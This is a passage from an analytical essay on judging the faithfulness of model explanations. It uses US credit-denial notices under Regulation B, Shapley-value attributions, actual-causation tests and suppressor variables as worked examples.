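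The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Accuracy takes priority over plausibility, since the lender has to disclose the actual reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, as may happen with "age of automobile".

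The notice may list "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The regulation does not set a number of reasons or a method for choosing them, although the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. One acceptable method is to name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score. Another uses the average for all applicants.

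These methods work well for a traditional scorecard that awards points for each factor and adds them up. On such a scorecard, a factor's Shapley value, the effect of changing it alone and its shortfall in points are the same number if all three use the same reference values. The three measures can differ when factors interact, as factors often do in machine-learning models, because a factor may not have its own number of points.

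In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on notices for decisions by complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau's 2026 revision of Regulation B removed the "effects test", under which a policy could count as discriminatory because of its results. Shanklin and colleagues note that neither change affected the provisions that require accurate reasons.

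### Four factors and two reasons

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons using Shapley values. They compare the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve, divide the difference in risk score among the factors, and name the factors with the largest shares. The risk score is the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse for the applicant.

The choice of reference can change the reasons. Suppose high utilisation (using much of the available credit) adds 3 points compared with an excellent applicant but 2 compared with one who barely qualifies, and a missed payment adds 2.5 points in both comparisons. The top reason is then utilisation against the excellent applicant but the missed payment against the borderline one. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the borderline because applicants should learn from a notice where they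 fell short of approval. The bank's procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

They find it harder to decide how to treat factors that interact. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (missed payments) independently adds 3 points and inquiries (recent credit applications) independently add 2.5, for a total of 9.5.

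Shapley values average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change from the reference value to the applicant's value. Short history and high utilisation add 4 points only when both are present, so whichever changes second adds all 4. Each comes second in half the orders, so each gets 2. A notice with two reasons then names delinquency and inquiries, although correcting the history or the utilisation alone would lower the score more than correcting either of those. If the lender had recorded the utilisation wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

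In defence of Shapley values, they count each point only once. The effects of correcting each factor alone are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, which add up to 13.5, well over the actual difference of 9.5. Ranking by these effects also doesn't guarantee the most useful notice, as a comparison of three possible notices shows:

| Reasons named | Mean Shapley value | Correlation | Fall in risk score if the applicant corrects both |
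|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 2.75 | 0.69 | 5.5 |
| Short history and delinquency | 2.5 | 0.60 | 7 |
| Short history and high utilisation | 2 | 0.43 | 4 |

The correlation comes from Shanklin and colleagues' reconstruction of the bank's ranking. They replace different groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and correlate the fall in the risk score with the share of the named reasons that are in the group. The Shapley weighting gives all groups of t out of m factors a combined weight proportional to 1 / (t(m − t)). The correlation always ranks notices of the same length in the same order as the mean Shapley value does.

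Someone who can correct only one factor should start with the history or the utilisation. But for someone who can correct two, a notice that names both is the worst of the three, because the second correction has no further effect. Short history and delinquency would be the best pair to name, but neither Shapley values nor individual effects select it. The lender could avoid the problem in this case by naming all four factors, which the regulation allows, but this won't work for a model with dozens of interacting factors.

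It also matters whether we are explaining the score or the decision. Suppose the lender denies credit when the total is above 6. Correcting the history alone lowers it to 5.5, which is enough for approval. Correcting delinquency alone leaves it at 6.5, and correcting inquiries alone leaves it at 7. The Shapley notice would therefore name two factors that could not individually reverse the denial and omit two that could.

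### When either factor is enough

In the opposite case, either a short history or high utilisation triggers the whole 4-point penalty. When both are present, correcting only one leaves the penalty unchanged, so a method that measures individual effects gives both a score of 0.

| Factor | Shapley value in both cases | Effect of correcting it alone if the penalty needs both factors | Effect of correcting it alone if either factor triggers the penalty |
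|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so the applicant can't tell from them whether one correction would remove the penalty or both are needed. Individual effects differ between the cases, but in the mirror case they suggest that neither factor contributes to the penalty.

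Philosophers call the opposite case, in which an event has two sufficient causes, overdetermination. They discuss it as part of actual causation, the question of what caused a particular event. The simplest test is whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause, and it fails in cases of overdetermination. Suppose two people each set a fire that would have burned down a house alone. The house would still have burned down with only one of the fires, so the test implies, absurdly, that neither fire was a cause.

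One solution is the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts a factor as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. In the mirror case, a short history and high utilisation are each enough to trigger the penalty, so both count as causes. In the original case, a sufficient set has to contain both factors, so both count again. The test combines the ideas behind comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but applies them to each possible set of factors instead of only the set an explanation names.

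Under Joseph Halpern's 2015 definition, which revises his earlier work with Judea Pearl, the cause is the smallest set of factors whose change would have prevented the outcome, while some other facts may be held as they were. In the mirror case, the cause of the penalty is the short history and high utilisation together. This is more informative for an applicant, who learns that both need correcting.

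Definitions of actual causation can therefore keep a lender from omitting a factor just because another one would have had the same effect, but they don't establish which causes are principal. With a limit of 6, all four factors are at least part of a cause of the denial in either case, and if the notice has room for only two, the lender still has to choose which to list.

A related problem is preemption, in which one cause acts first and a backup would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a lender automatically denies anyone with a recent bankruptcy and scores only the remaining applicants. Suppose one applicant has a recent bankruptcy and would also have failed the scoring. Removing the bankruptcy from the application doesn't change the decision, so a test that compares decisions would give it no importance. But the bankruptcy caused the denial, and the CFPB's interpretation requires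 the lender to disclose a factor that caused an automatic denial.

An evaluator can reach the same conclusion with Halpern's definition by holding fixed the fact that the scoring step never issued a denial. But the evaluator has to know that the system has two steps and which one ran. The decisions alone don't show this, because another system could give the same decision for every application while scoring everyone first. This is a strong argument for looking at the internal computation, at least where a system has identifiable steps. It is less clear what would count as a backup inside a single neural network.

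### The limits of the three-part account

Shanklin and colleagues limit their account to attributions and rationales, which they judge by comparing a fixed model's outputs for different inputs. They exclude ROAR because it retrains the model. Under their rules, the evaluator cannot use the model's responses to choose the comparisons, which also seems to exclude Ge and colleagues' search for replacements that change the answer. Tests of internal states and most written explanations would need a different account.

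This restriction weakens one of Shanklin and colleagues' conclusions. They argue that the eight criteria share one concept of faithfulness and only fill in its details differently, whereas rival views of fairness disagree about the concept itself. Their evidence is that all eight criteria judge an explanation by the model's outputs, but the framework admits only criteria that do. Someone who thinks an explanation must match the model's internal computation may have a different concept of faithfulness, and no choice of inputs would settle that disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues mention this view as an example of a rival concept, and claim their conclusion only for the kinds of explanation they study.

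Some disagreements may also be measurement error. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores changed when they filled removed pixels with random colours instead of the average colour. Few readers would take a heat map to be a claim about one fill colour and not the other, so the difference looks like measurement error. However, comparing an applicant with a borderline case instead of an excellent one does change the claim. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of reference can either introduce error or change the claim, depending on the setting and the method.

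Their case study supports the idea that an explanation's use can narrow the choice of criterion, but not that it always settles the choice. The purpose of a credit notice gave them good reason to use a borderline reference but did not settle how to treat interactions. They also left the rules for assessing and combining comparisons to future work. Notices should both discourage discrimination and help applicants improve, and these purposes can call for different information. For the 58-year-old, the first purpose requires the company to disclose the effect of age, while information about experience would be more useful for the second.

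A flexible account could also give developers an excuse to pick whichever criterion favours their method. Evaluators can guard against this by choosing the criterion before they see the scores. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the choices and their justification so that others can challenge them.

### The call for formal problem definitions

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, also think that different uses require different criteria, but they object that researchers have invented algorithms first and looked for uses afterwards, often without defining what a correct explanation would be. They propose starting with what users need to know, turning that into a formal problem, and then designing a method and testing it on data with known answers.

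Their main example is the suppressor, a feature that doesn't predict the target but helps a model correct another feature. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would subtract the normal value for the patient's age from the reading. If the normal value is 120 at age 40 and 140 at age 70, a 70-year-old with a reading of 145 is 5 above normal. Changing only the age to 40 makes the same reading 25 above normal, so age would count as important in a removal test.

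The simplest version has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The input x₂ is unrelated to the target y, and together they determine x₁ = y − x₂. The best model adds the inputs, because x₁ + x₂ = y. If x₂ changes in the world, x₁ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, and the output stays the same. If an evaluator edits x₂ but leaves x₁ alone, the output changes. So x₂ has a direct effect on the output but no total effect.

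Haufe and colleagues conclude that removal tests can make misleading attributions look faithful. They propose that many uses of attributions require, at minimum, that a feature receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the target. Gradient methods, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can all violate this requirement, as can the weights of a simple linear model, which people often consider self-explanatory.

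This is a good condition for a scientist looking for signs of a disease, but a poor one for judging whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The model in the example does use age, and an explanation that left it out couldn't account for the difference between 5 and 25. But it would be a mistake to infer that age is related to the disease. The same caution applies to inferring discrimination. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute only to remove irrelevant differences from another feature. That can't fully explain the age effect in the CV model, because 14 points of it remain when experience changes along with age.

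The credit example shows why a formal definition isn't enough. Shapley values have an exact definition, and the bank's procedure solves the clear problem of how to divide the difference between two risk scores. But the mathematics can't establish whether the largest shares are the "principal reasons" for a denial. Haufe and colleagues similarly concede that there is no ready formal way to validate a formalisation itself, and they want people from different disciplines and professions to agree on whether it captures what users need.

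Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set a somewhat looser standard. They accept problem statements that aren't purely mathematical, particularly where human judgement is involved, as long as they specify what is being explained and to whom. For the rejected applicant, it might be enough to ask whether the model would have rated the same CV "qualified" with only the age changed to 34, which the recruiter has already answered by making that edit.
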